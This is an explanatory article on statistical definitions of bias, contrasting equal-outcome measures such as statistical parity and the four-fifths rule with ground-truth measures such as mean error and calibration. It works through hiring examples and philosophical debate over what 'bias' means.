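# Statistical Definitions of Bias: Equal Outcomes versus Ground Truth

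## What a claim of bias measures, and against what

Bias is a systematic departure from a reference point, the value a result is compared with. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased relative to the person's real weight. People use the same word for a hiring manager who turns down women, an exam on which one group scores lower than another, and a computer program that picks some applicants for interview and rejects the rest. In these cases the reference point is less obvious. Two people may agree on every number and still disagree about whether a hiring test is biased, because they compare the numbers with different things.

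There are two competing families of statistical definitions of bias. Under the first, a selection process is biased when it gives the favourable decision to different shares of two groups, so the reference point is a difference of zero. Under the second, it is biased when its decisions depart from the ground truth, the fact that a decision should track, such as whether an applicant can do the job. If two groups differ in the ground truth, accurate decisions will favour them at different rates, and the process will be biased under the first definition but not the second. Both families come from an older and narrower idea in statistics, the bias of an estimator.

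### The bias of an estimator

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. A pollster who asks 1,000 voters about a candidate and reports the share in favour is using one, and the unknown quantity is the share among all voters. Another sample of 1,000 would have produced a slightly different guess. Statisticians therefore judge the rule by its behaviour over all the samples that might have turned up. They write E[estimate] for the average guess over those samples, and define bias as the distance between that average and the truth:

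Bias = E[estimate] − true value

An estimator is unbiased when its errors, the differences between its estimates and the true value, have a mean of zero, so that overestimates balance underestimates. The sign of a bias matters in practice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) applies the definition to an estimator that machine-learning researchers use to report how well a method should perform after a given number of training attempts. That estimator is too low on average, so researchers may conclude that a method is worse than it is.

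The usual classroom case is the variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Suppose a researcher draws five numbers at random from a population and wants the population's variance, σ². The natural rule is to work out the mean of the five, square each number's distance from that mean, add up the squares and divide by five. This rule gives an answer that is too small on average, because the mean of the five numbers sits closer to those five numbers than the population's mean does. The algebra for n numbers shows by how much:

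sum of (number − sample mean)² = sum of (number − true mean)² − n × (sample mean − true mean)²

On average, the first term on the right equals nσ². The sample mean has a variance of σ²/n, so the last term averages σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives (n − 1)/n of the true variance. If n = 5 and the true variance is 10, the estimates average 8, so the bias is −2. Dividing the sum by four instead of five removes the bias, an adjustment statisticians call Bessel's correction.

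An unbiased estimator is right on average, but its individual guesses may still scatter widely. Statisticians often combine bias and scatter in the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimator. Hardy points out in *An Illuminating Counterexample* that the biased rule for the variance has a smaller mean squared error than the corrected one when the data follow a normal distribution. For five numbers, the errors are 0.36σ⁴ and 0.50σ⁴. Hardy's stronger example concerns random events such as calls to a switchboard. From the number of calls in one minute, a statistician must estimate the probability that no calls will come in the next two. The only unbiased rule is to answer 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, so after three calls the estimated probability is −1. The errors average to zero over all possible counts, but hardly any single answer is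 sensible. *Introduction to probability and statistics* (2024) has a milder example, in which an unbiased estimator produces a value that the sample has already ruled out.

### Two quantities that can differ from zero

A statistician who checks an estimator for bias asks whether its average error is zero. A journalist who calls a hiring program biased because it passes 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women is also comparing a number with zero, but that number is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, which is calculated without any true value. (A selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision.)

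A small example shows how equal outcomes and ground truth differ as standards for measuring bias. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a job, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The base rates, the shares of each group who are qualified, are therefore 0.50 and 0.30. The example assumes for now that everyone agrees on who is qualified, since errors in the records raise a separate problem.

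A perfect screener, whether a person or a program, selects exactly the qualified applicants, 50 from A and 30 from B. Its outcome gap, the difference between the two selection rates, is 0.20, and B's selection rate is 0.6 times A's.

Another screener selects 40 applicants from each group, so its outcome gap is zero. Measured against the truth, its mean error for each group is the group's selection rate minus its base rate, which is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 for A and 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 for B. However well the screener chooses within each group, it must reject at least ten qualified applicants from A and accept at least ten unqualified ones from B. An auditor who looked only at the whole pool would miss this, because 80 of the 200 applicants are qualified and 80 are selected, so the pooled mean error is zero.

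A screener with a mean error of zero selects as many people from each group as can do the job, but like an unbiased estimator, it can still be wrong in many individual cases. For example, a screener could draw 50 names from A and 30 from B by lottery. The mean error would be zero in both groups, but on average 25 of the 50 people selected from A and 21 of the 30 from B would be unable to do the job.

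### The gap identity

The outcome gap and the mean errors are tied together by arithmetic. A group's selection rate equals its base rate plus its mean error, because that is how the mean error is defined. Writing this down for A and for B and subtracting one line from the other gives:

outcome gap = (base rate of A − base rate of B) + (mean error of A − mean error of B)

The equation holds for any screener and any pool of applicants. In the example, the base-rate gap is always 0.20 because it depends only on the applicants, while the other two quantities change with the screener. The table adds a strict screener, which selects ten too few from each group, and a tilted one, which selects correctly from A but selects ten too few from B.

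| Screener | Selected from A | Selected from B | Outcome gap | Mean error, A | Mean error, B | Mean error of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 40 | 40 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Strict | 40 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Tilted | 50 | 20 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

In each row, the outcome gap equals the base-rate gap of 0.20 plus the difference in mean errors, shown in the last column. People who define bias as unequal outcomes call a screener unbiased when the outcome gap is zero, and only the equal-numbers screener passes. Under the ground-truth definition, a screener is unbiased when the difference in mean errors is zero, so the perfect screener and the strict one pass while the equal-numbers screener fails. No screener can pass both tests in this pool, because the two quantities always differ by 0.20. The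 definitions agree only when base rates are equal. If 40 applicants in each group were qualified, for example, the outcome gap would equal the difference in mean errors, and both tests would give the same result for every screener.

Someone might also use the outcome gap to estimate how unequally a screener errs between the groups, perhaps because selection rates are easy to count and qualifications are hard to establish. By the identity, this estimate is off by the base-rate gap, which is 0.20 here. For the tilted screener, it gives 0.30 when the real difference in error is 0.10. This is a serious objection to using the outcome gap as a measure of error. It doesn't apply to someone who uses the gap because they believe a fair process owes the groups equal shares, the condition statisticians call statistical parity.

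Ground-truth definitions also differ in what they require. The strict screener has the same mean error for both groups, so the last term is zero, even though it is wrong on average about each. A more demanding test would require the mean error to be zero in A and in B separately. Other ground-truth definitions, such as calibration, compare scores with the truth in finer detail.

### How researchers mix the two up

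Machine-learning research uses the word "bias" for both ideas, and this has harmed the literature. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) examined 415 papers. They started with papers that had "bias" or "fair" in the title from four machine-learning and fairness conferences, then followed citations in both directions. They sorted the papers under two formal definitions. In both definitions, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the true answer and A is the group.

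- A model has "Type I" bias if its performance d(Ŷ, Y), measured against the true answer, differs between groups for at least one measure of performance.
- A model has "Type II" bias if P(Ŷ | A = a), the probability of a given prediction, differs between groups. The true answer plays no part.

The standard example of uneven performance is a face-recognition system that recognises men more reliably than women. The standard example of dependence on group is a bank's loan system that approves one group more often than another. Li and colleagues counted 253 papers on uneven performance, 246 on dependence where the data record the group, and 38 on dependence on an attribute that the data did not label or the researchers did not know in advance. Some papers addressed both uneven performance and dependence.

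Li and colleagues found that papers often confuse dependence with uneven performance. Some papers on dependence cite the uneven accuracy of face recognition as their motivation, and some papers on face recognition cite dependence. "Gender bias" means uneven performance in one paper and dependence in another, while the same phenomenon is also called "minority group bias", "dataset bias" and other names. Some researchers try to reduce dependence but measure success by differences in true and false positive rates, which are the shares of truly positive and truly negative people whom a model selects. Li and colleagues suspect that the confusion is partly historical, because "bias" first meant prejudice in human decisions and researchers extended it to unequal performance once they began to judge models by their accuracy.

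To show that either problem can occur without the other, they trained simple classifiers on artificial data. In one experiment, a group made up about one per cent of the training data, and its correct cut-off differed from the majority's. The classifier learned the majority's cut-off. On test data it gave the positive prediction to 33.3 per cent of each group, but it was right for 100 per cent of the majority group and only 65.33 per cent of the other. Comparing outcomes alone would have missed this difference in accuracy.

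Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their other experiment than it supports. In the training data, each group was almost always paired with one particular answer, and the classifier learned to rely on group membership. On balanced test data, where half of each group was truly positive, it gave the positive prediction to 35.9 per cent of one group and 64.6 per cent of the other. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 85.98 and 85.97 per cent, so Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier shows dependence but not uneven performance. But the mean errors are about −0.14 and +0.15. Nearly all the mistakes in one group reject people who should have passed, and nearly all those in the other accept people who should have failed. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate would differ between the groups, and Li and colleagues include it among their measures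 of performance, so on their own definition this classifier has both kinds of bias.

The screener that selects 40 applicants from each group does the same thing. At its best it is right about 90 people in each group, but the ten errors differ, because it rejects qualified applicants in one group and selects unqualified applicants in the other. The perfect screener better illustrates what Li and colleagues wanted to show. Its predictions depend on group because the facts do, and it makes no errors in either group.

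### What makes a reference point the right one

Arithmetic cannot settle which side of the identity should be called bias, and philosophers have tried to say what the word commits a speaker to. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe algorithmic bias in its most neutral sense as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, which can vary. Their example is a university's model for predicting which students will succeed. The model is statistically biased if its predictions depart from the record of past students, and it may be morally biased if they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Stafford, in *good bias*, describes the same structure in the psychology of judgement, where a researcher cannot identify a bias without assuming a standard that people fail to meet. Many of the early studies took that standard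 from logic and probability theory.

In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly generalizes this observation in his norm-theoretic account, which defines a bias as a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The word has a pejorative sense, as when someone criticizes a judge as biased, and a non-pejorative one, as when someone calls a coin biased because it lands heads more often than a fair coin would. In the pejorative sense, the norm must be a genuine one that people ought to follow. The theory explains why accusations of bias so often produce counter-accusations. If the two sides accept different norms, each will see the other as departing from the right one. Someone who thinks employers owe the groups equal shares will call the perfect screener biased, while someone who thinks employers owe each applicant an accurate decision will call the screener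 that selects 40 from each group biased.

Critics reply that systematic departures from a norm are common and that many of them are not biases. Kelly discusses a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake in long division. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a basketball referee who always calls the foul on the attacking player, even when the defender has stepped in the way, and does so equally often for both teams. The referee breaks the rules systematically, but the reviewer judges this to be incompetence, not bias.

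This case bears on the statistical question because the referee closely resembles the strict screener, which selects ten too few from each group. A statistician would call that screener biased, since its mean error is −0.10. Many ordinary speakers would call it too strict but not biased, because both groups lose the same number of places. (Even this is open to dispute, since losing ten places is a heavier burden on B's 30 qualified applicants than on A's 50.) If the reviewer's intuition is right, people ordinarily use "bias" to mean a difference between groups, not an error common to everyone. Kelly defends the theory as an explication, a sharpened version of a loose concept that may depart from common usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks the departures are too large for that defence.

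Kelly also holds that many biases violate a norm of symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. The norm fits both definitions, depending on what counts as alike. If the two groups of applicants are the like cases, selecting 50 from A and 30 from B violates it. If any two qualified applicants are like cases, selecting 40 from each group violates it, because a screener that chooses as well as it can will select every qualified applicant from B but only four in five from A. The reviewer favours likeness in the relevant respect and observes that an admissions policy need not be biased merely because it treats more qualified applicants differently from less qualified ones. This is the ground-truth position, and it rests on a judgement that qualification is the relevant respect.

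The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a rival theory, the functional account. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) describes a bias as whatever leads a thinker or machine from evidence that fits many conclusions to one in particular, so a bias is not in itself an error. The human visual system, for example, receives a flat image that could come from countless scenes and settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption usually serves people well but sometimes produces an illusion. Machine-learning researchers similarly use "inductive bias" for what a program needs in order to generalise from its examples. The philosopher Louise Antony holds a related view. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) observes that a bent coin is harmless in a magician's act but becomes wrong in a bet against people who think it is fair.

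On the functional account, every real screener is biased, because a CV never establishes whether someone can do a job, so calling a screener biased in this sense is not a criticism. Johnson accepts that the account then needs a further theory of what makes the bad biases bad, which brings back the dispute over norms. The account explains how a screener reaches its decisions, but not whether 50 and 30 or 40 and 40 is the right result.

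Philosophers were still arguing over whether "bias" can be a neutral word when *Philosophical Studies* published a symposium on Kelly's book in 2025. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues that the distinction between a pejorative and a non-pejorative sense fails to serve the purposes Kelly needs it for, including protecting the theory against apparent counterexamples. Berker also doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse, and argues against Johnson that many typical cases of bias have little to do with evidence that leaves the answer open.

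Statisticians can define a technical term however they like, so Berker's argument doesn't threaten the formula for an estimator's bias. The difficulty comes when the term is used outside statistics textbooks. A company that reads in an audit that its hiring test is "biased" will take this as an accusation, even if the auditor meant only that an average was off by 0.10 or that two selection rates differed. If Berker is right, the company has understood the word correctly, and an auditor who wants to report a number without making an accusation should use another word.

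This dispute has already arisen in research on hiring. In some experiments, people judge job applicants, and psychologists count their reliance on stereotypes as biased error. The psychologist Joseph Cesario objected that acting on a stereotype may not be an error from a Bayesian perspective, since someone who knows little about an individual sensibly starts from what is known about the group. In the example, an employer who could not tell the applicants apart and put each B applicant's chance of being qualified at 30 per cent would be right on average. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand “bias” as a thick concept*, answers that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call such decisions biased and erroneous, because they reflect discrimination that is illegal and morally condemnable. (A thick concept both describes and evaluates, like "cruel".) On Kelly's definition, Cesario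 and Seppälä could both be right, each about a different norm, but they would still disagree about whether an employer owes an applicant an accurate guess or a judgement that ignores the applicant's group.

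## Bias as unequal outcomes

The simplest way to define bias is to put the reference point at equal selection rates, so that the size of the outcome gap measures the bias. Writing Ŷ = 1 for the favourable decision, a process satisfies statistical parity when

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Researchers also call this condition demographic parity, or independence because the decision is statistically independent of group membership. If parity holds, learning that someone got the job reveals nothing about which group the person belongs to. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) counts this as one of parity's advantages, although the paper is better known for its objections to parity.

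### The case for equal rates

The main advantage of parity is that an auditor can check it without knowing who is qualified. Calculating a screener's mean error requires that knowledge, and the auditor usually has only a label, a recorded stand-in for the ground truth such as a performance rating or a past hiring decision. Any fault in the label affects the measurement. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School, which its builders based on records of earlier screening by hand. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often, and the program came to link race and birthplace with rejection. An auditor who compared the program's decisions with those records would have treated the decisions that caused the problem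 as correct, but could have compared admission rates by group without using the records.

Parity is also easy for outsiders to check. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications had gone through pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The company trained each model to tell at least 50 of a client's current employees from random profiles in its database, so the researchers could not tell from the data which applicants would have done the job well. They could still compare selection rates, which required only the software's recommendation and the applicant's race, but the comparison was incomplete because about 60 per cent of applicants had not reported their race.

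A third argument is that the employer should have to explain a gap in rates, because it holds the scores and performance records, which a rejected applicant rarely sees. Treating equal rates as the starting point puts that burden on the employer. American courts take roughly this approach in disparate impact cases, which challenge neutral practices that burden one group more than another. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that the plaintiff's statistics do not establish discrimination, but they oblige the employer to justify the practice.

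The case for parity is strongest when there is no reason to expect the groups to differ. Few people believe that left-handed accountants are worse at their jobs than right-handed ones. If a firm passed 40 per cent of right-handed applicants and 30 per cent of left-handed ones, most people would suspect the firm's methods. The gap identity supports this suspicion. If the base rates are equal, the firm must err by 0.10 more against left-handers than against right-handers, and an auditor can work this out without any labels.

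### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

An auditor can express unequal selection rates as a difference or as a ratio, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the running example, with 100 applicants from each group, the perfect screener selects 50 from A and 30 from B, and the strict one selects 40 and 20. Both have a difference of 0.20, but their ratios are 0.60 and 0.50, because the strict screener selects ten fewer people from each group, which is a larger fraction of B's total. When an employer selects very few people, the difference is small even if the ratio is low. For example, rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio of 0.50.

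The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule, which American enforcement agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an employer that selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74, which is below the threshold. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the rule as parity with some leeway. One of the agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

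The perfect screener has a ratio of 0.60, which fails the rule. Suppose the employer still wants 80 people and changes the mix only as much as the rule requires. Selecting 45 from A and 35 from B gives a ratio of 0.78, which is too low, while selecting 44 and 36 gives 0.82, which passes. With that mix, the employer would reject six qualified applicants from A and accept six unqualified ones from B, making 12 mistakes. Exact parity, with 40 selected from each group, would cause at least 20 mistakes.

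The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. If a firm passes 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.95, well above the 0.80 minimum, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, found a related problem when auditing COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Black defendants received medium or high scores at 1.81 times the rate of other defendants. Since 1.81 is above 0.80, the auditing tool recorded a pass on the ratio, even though the difference between the two rates, 0.26, exceeded the tool's limit of 0.20. A minimum ratio makes sense only for an outcome that people want, and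 a high risk score is not one. Dividing the other defendants' rate by the Black defendants' rate gives a ratio of 0.55, which is below the minimum.

### Large gaps and lucky gaps

The four-fifths calculation leaves out the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 against men.

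A significance test addresses this by asking how often chance would produce such a gap if both groups had the same underlying probability of selection. Bommasani and colleagues use a common version, which divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck:

z = (rate of A − rate of B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

p is the share of applicants selected from both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time. The table shows three employers.

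| Applicants per group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.91 | No |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | Yes | 2.89 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | No | 2.83 | Yes |

With ten applicants per group, the ratio is well below the threshold, but luck could easily explain it. With 10,000, a gap of two percentage points is small but very unlikely to be luck. Even the gap at the larger of Raghavan and Kim's two firms is not significant (z = 1.63). At the same rates, z would reach 1.96, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, with about 145 applicants of each sex.

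The four-fifths calculation can therefore mislead in both directions, as *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found when the rule was new. If two groups of 100 applicants each have the same 25 per cent chance of selection, luck will push one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's more than a third of the time. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, one of 34 comparisons fell below the threshold. A model selected 50 per cent of applications with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The comparison used only 24 invented profiles, so the researchers treated the ratio as a reason to look further and did not call it adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if it fails both tests.

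Whether statistical significance matters depends on why someone cares about the gap. The employer with ten applicants per group selected 50 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other, whatever the result of a significance test. The test helps judge whether the process behind those decisions would treat the next applicants the same way. It therefore matters to someone who takes the gap as a sign of a faulty process, but not to someone who thinks each round of hiring should select equal shares of each group.

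### Which people to count

An auditor calculating a selection rate has to choose whom to count in the denominator. Suppose the people who could have applied for the job in the running example live in a town with 1,000 adults from group A and 400 from group B. The perfect screener still selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, but their selection rates depend on the auditor's choice.

| Comparison pool | Size, A | Size, B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Lower rate divided by higher |
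|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60, against B |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Residents | 1,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.67, against A |

The same decisions disadvantage B among applicants, treat the groups equally among the qualified, and disadvantage A among residents. B does better among residents because a quarter of its adults applied, compared with a tenth of A's. Comparing shares gives the same answers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that parity holds exactly when a group's share of those selected matches its share of the pool. B makes up 37.5 per cent of the people hired, compared with 50 per cent of applicants, 37.5 per cent of qualified applicants and about 29 per cent of residents.

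Each pool has a weakness. Counting only qualified applicants requires labels, and the main advantage of parity is that it doesn't need them. Counting residents includes people who don't want the job. Counting all applicants makes the result depend on who applies, which an employer can influence. Raghavan and Kim note that a recruitment drive can bring in more applicants from a disadvantaged group, and that discrimination can discourage them. A firm with a reputation for hostility might get applications only from the strongest members of a group and satisfy parity by hiring them at the same rate as everyone else. Watkins and colleagues give the example of firefighters who work in Brooklyn. An analyst might compare the women in the force with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City. They conclude that no general rule can settle such choices.

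The pool can also be too broad. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the pymetrics positions, they found that the software had recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when they took each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions. About a quarter of Black candidates' applications went to those positions. The researchers compare this with a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate.

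### Comparing like with like

Dividing applicants by position is one case of a more general idea. Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on stated legitimate factors, which the formula below calls L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, L = l), for every value l

Suppose an employer selects 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the groups differ in how many applicants have a degree. If the definition of bias accounts for education, graduates must have the same chance of selection whether they are in A or B, and the same goes for non-graduates.

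| | A: applicants | A: selected | B: applicants | B: selected | Selection rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 60 | 45 | 28 | 21 | 0.75 |
| No degree | 40 | 5 | 72 | 9 | 0.125 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 0.50 and 0.30 |

The gap of 0.20 disappears once we control for the degree, because it arises only from more of A's applicants having degrees. If the work requires a degree, the table is a good defence of the employer's hiring. But if the degree is irrelevant and 40 applicants in each group could do the job, the employer hires ten too many from A and ten too few from B. Conditional parity still holds in that case, because controlling for the degree hides the effect of preferring graduates.

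An employer can always make a gap disappear by choosing which factors to control for. If the decision depends only on a score, everyone with the same score gets the same decision, so the process satisfies conditional parity given the score, even if the score is unfair to one group. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that employers can exploit the choice of factors, and recommend leaving it to domain experts or legal officials. Each added factor also leaves fewer people to compare. In their example, matching 12 applicants on education and experience leaves only six. Two women and two men share one combination, and one woman and one man share another. With so few people, any gap could be due to chance.

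In other cases controlling for a factor corrects a mistake. In 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, men had a clearly higher admission rate than women overall, but the gap mostly disappeared or reversed within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that simple parity is vulnerable to it. Dividing the pool removed most of the gap at Berkeley but revealed one in the pymetrics data. In both cases someone must first judge which factors are legitimate, and the result of conditional parity depends mostly on that judgement.

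### Objections and replies

Dwork and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still treat people in a blatantly unfair way. In one of their examples, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later justify discriminating against them. Something similar could easily happen in the running example if the employer chose 40 qualified people from A with care and drew 40 names from B by lottery. On average, only 12 of the 40 from B would be able to do the job, whereas careful selection would have found all 30 who can. The selection rates would be equal, but a year later the employer's records would make hiring from B look like a mistake. Dwork and colleagues also mention a milder version, in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates and the firms choose those candidates less carefully.

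Equal hiring rates can be unfair even without malice. If talented students in one group tend to study engineering and talented students in another tend to study finance, a firm that looks for the same degree in everyone may hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in one of them. Equal rates for a group as a whole also don't guarantee equal rates for the women in it, or for any other subgroup.

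Defenders can reply that parity was meant only as a necessary condition, so unequal rates show bias but equal rates do not show its absence. This reply works without any assumption about base rates. It also helps their case that ground-truth definitions can have the same weakness, since a lottery for 50 places in A and 30 in B has a mean error of zero. Makhlouf and colleagues agree that people can game several definitions, though they find parity particularly easy to game. However, defenders who make this reply can no longer certify a process as unbiased without labels, because an auditor has to know who could do the job to catch the careless employer.

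Dwork and colleagues also propose imposing parity by matching members of one group to the most similar members of the other and giving them similar outcomes, while treating similar people within each group alike. This prevents the lottery, but it requires a trusted measure of how similar two applicants are, which they say should ideally capture the ground truth.

Another objection is that parity forces an employer to reject qualified people. If the employer selects the same number s from each group, with s between 30 and 50, it must reject at least 50 − s qualified applicants from A and accept at least s − 30 unqualified ones from B. Changing s within this range shifts mistakes between the groups, but the minimum total is always 20, and any s outside the range makes it larger. Not every error under parity has this cause, though. Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate the objection with ten men,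 three of them qualified, and ten women, four of them qualified. The screener selects six from each group but misses half of the qualified women. Six places were enough for all four, so those women were rejected because the screener chose poorly, not because of parity.

Defenders can rightly reply that when jobs are scarce, equal outcomes don't require hiring unqualified people. If the employer has 20 jobs, it can give ten to each group and fill them all with qualified people. Most qualified applicants will miss out under any rule, because 80 of them are competing for 20 jobs. This works for up to 60 jobs, at which point group B runs out of qualified applicants. The groups don't need equal base rates, but the employer must be able to identify qualified people. An objector can still complain that qualified applicants have unequal odds. With 20 jobs, their chance is one in five in A and one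 in three in B.

The most serious objection to parity is that, in the running example, it counts a screener as biased even though the screener has made no mistakes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers call parity "non-conservative" because it often requires decisions to depart from the true distribution in each group.

One reply is that real screeners look perfect only because auditors judge them against faulty labels. This is often reasonable, but it supports equal rates only with an assumption about base rates. Friedler and colleagues contrast two assumptions: "what you see is what you get", under which the records reflect people's abilities well, and "we're all equal", under which the groups do not differ in ability and any recorded difference is a measurement error. Hertweck and colleagues find that in this framework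 faulty measurement alone doesn't justify parity, because the groups might still differ. Suppose that records show 30 qualified applicants in B when the real number is 35. Correcting the records would reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.15, and equal rates would be right only if the real number were 50. Hertweck and colleagues also distinguish equal potential at birth from equal ability at the time of hiring, and only the second would make equal rates accurate. Some people argue for correcting a gap that is accurate but has unjust causes, which is a moral argument and doesn't depend on errors in the records.

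The other reply is to treat parity as a presumption that evidence can overturn. An unequal rate then requires an explanation, which an employer with a perfect screener can give. This approach needs no assumption about base rates and keeps most of the practical advantages of parity. Raghavan and Kim similarly accept parity tests for detecting possible discrimination after the fact but criticise developers who use them as a target when building a model. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) also treats a parity gap as a way to diagnose inequality and recommends equal error rates as the guide to correcting it. But accepting this reply means no longer defining bias as unequal outcomes, because the employer rebuts the presumption by showing who could do the job.

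## Bias as departure from the truth

An employer who answers a gap in selection rates by showing who could do the job has switched the benchmark for bias from equal selection rates to the ground truth. By this definition, a result is biased against a group only if it is systematically too low given the facts, and biased in the group's favour if it is systematically too high.

### The case for measuring against the facts

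People already judge most instruments by their accuracy. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in Cairo and 5 in Oslo is not biased against Oslo if those are the temperatures, and adjusting it until both readings matched would make it inaccurate. Defenders of the ground-truth view apply the same standard to hiring tests. If 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B can do the work, that difference existed before anyone took the test.

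Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make this argument about risk scores for criminal defendants. In Broward County, Florida, about 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests only approximate the true rate of reoffending and that past discrimination contributed to the difference. Still, they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying a pattern that exists. Governments can try to reduce the difference, but changing the scores would not reduce it.

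Measuring against the facts can also reveal bias even when outcomes are equal, as with the screener that selected 40 applicants from each group. An employer can use the sign and size of the mean error to see which group the screener underrates and by how much.

There is also an argument from the individual's side, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace to Robert Guion, who studied employment testing. In 1966 Guion called hiring unfairly discriminatory when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. An applicant can accept losing a job to someone more likely to do it well, but has a real complaint about losing it to someone equally likely to do it well from another group. Guion recognized that employers have to estimate the probability of success, because they can observe only who later succeeded.

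### Mean error and calibration

Many screeners, human or automated, make that estimate as a score and then apply a cut-off. Write S for the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified. The mean error for a group g is

mean error of g = E[S − Y | group g]

This is the same quantity as before, with a score in place of a yes-or-no decision, and it can still be zero when individual errors cancel out. Calibration is more demanding because it compares the groups at each score separately:

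P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B), for every score s

Researchers often add that both sides of the equation should equal s, so that 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that without this requirement, a program could give every person a score of one minus their true probability of being qualified and still satisfy the equation, even though it would rank everyone in reverse.

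The table gives a calibrated score for the same 200 applicants as before.

| Score | A: applicants | A: qualified | B: applicants | B: qualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 in both groups |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 80 | 16 | 0.20 in both groups |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 0.50 in A, 0.30 in B |

The average scores, 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B, match the base rates, so the mean error is zero in both groups. More of A's applicants have the higher score, but a score of 0.7 corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups.

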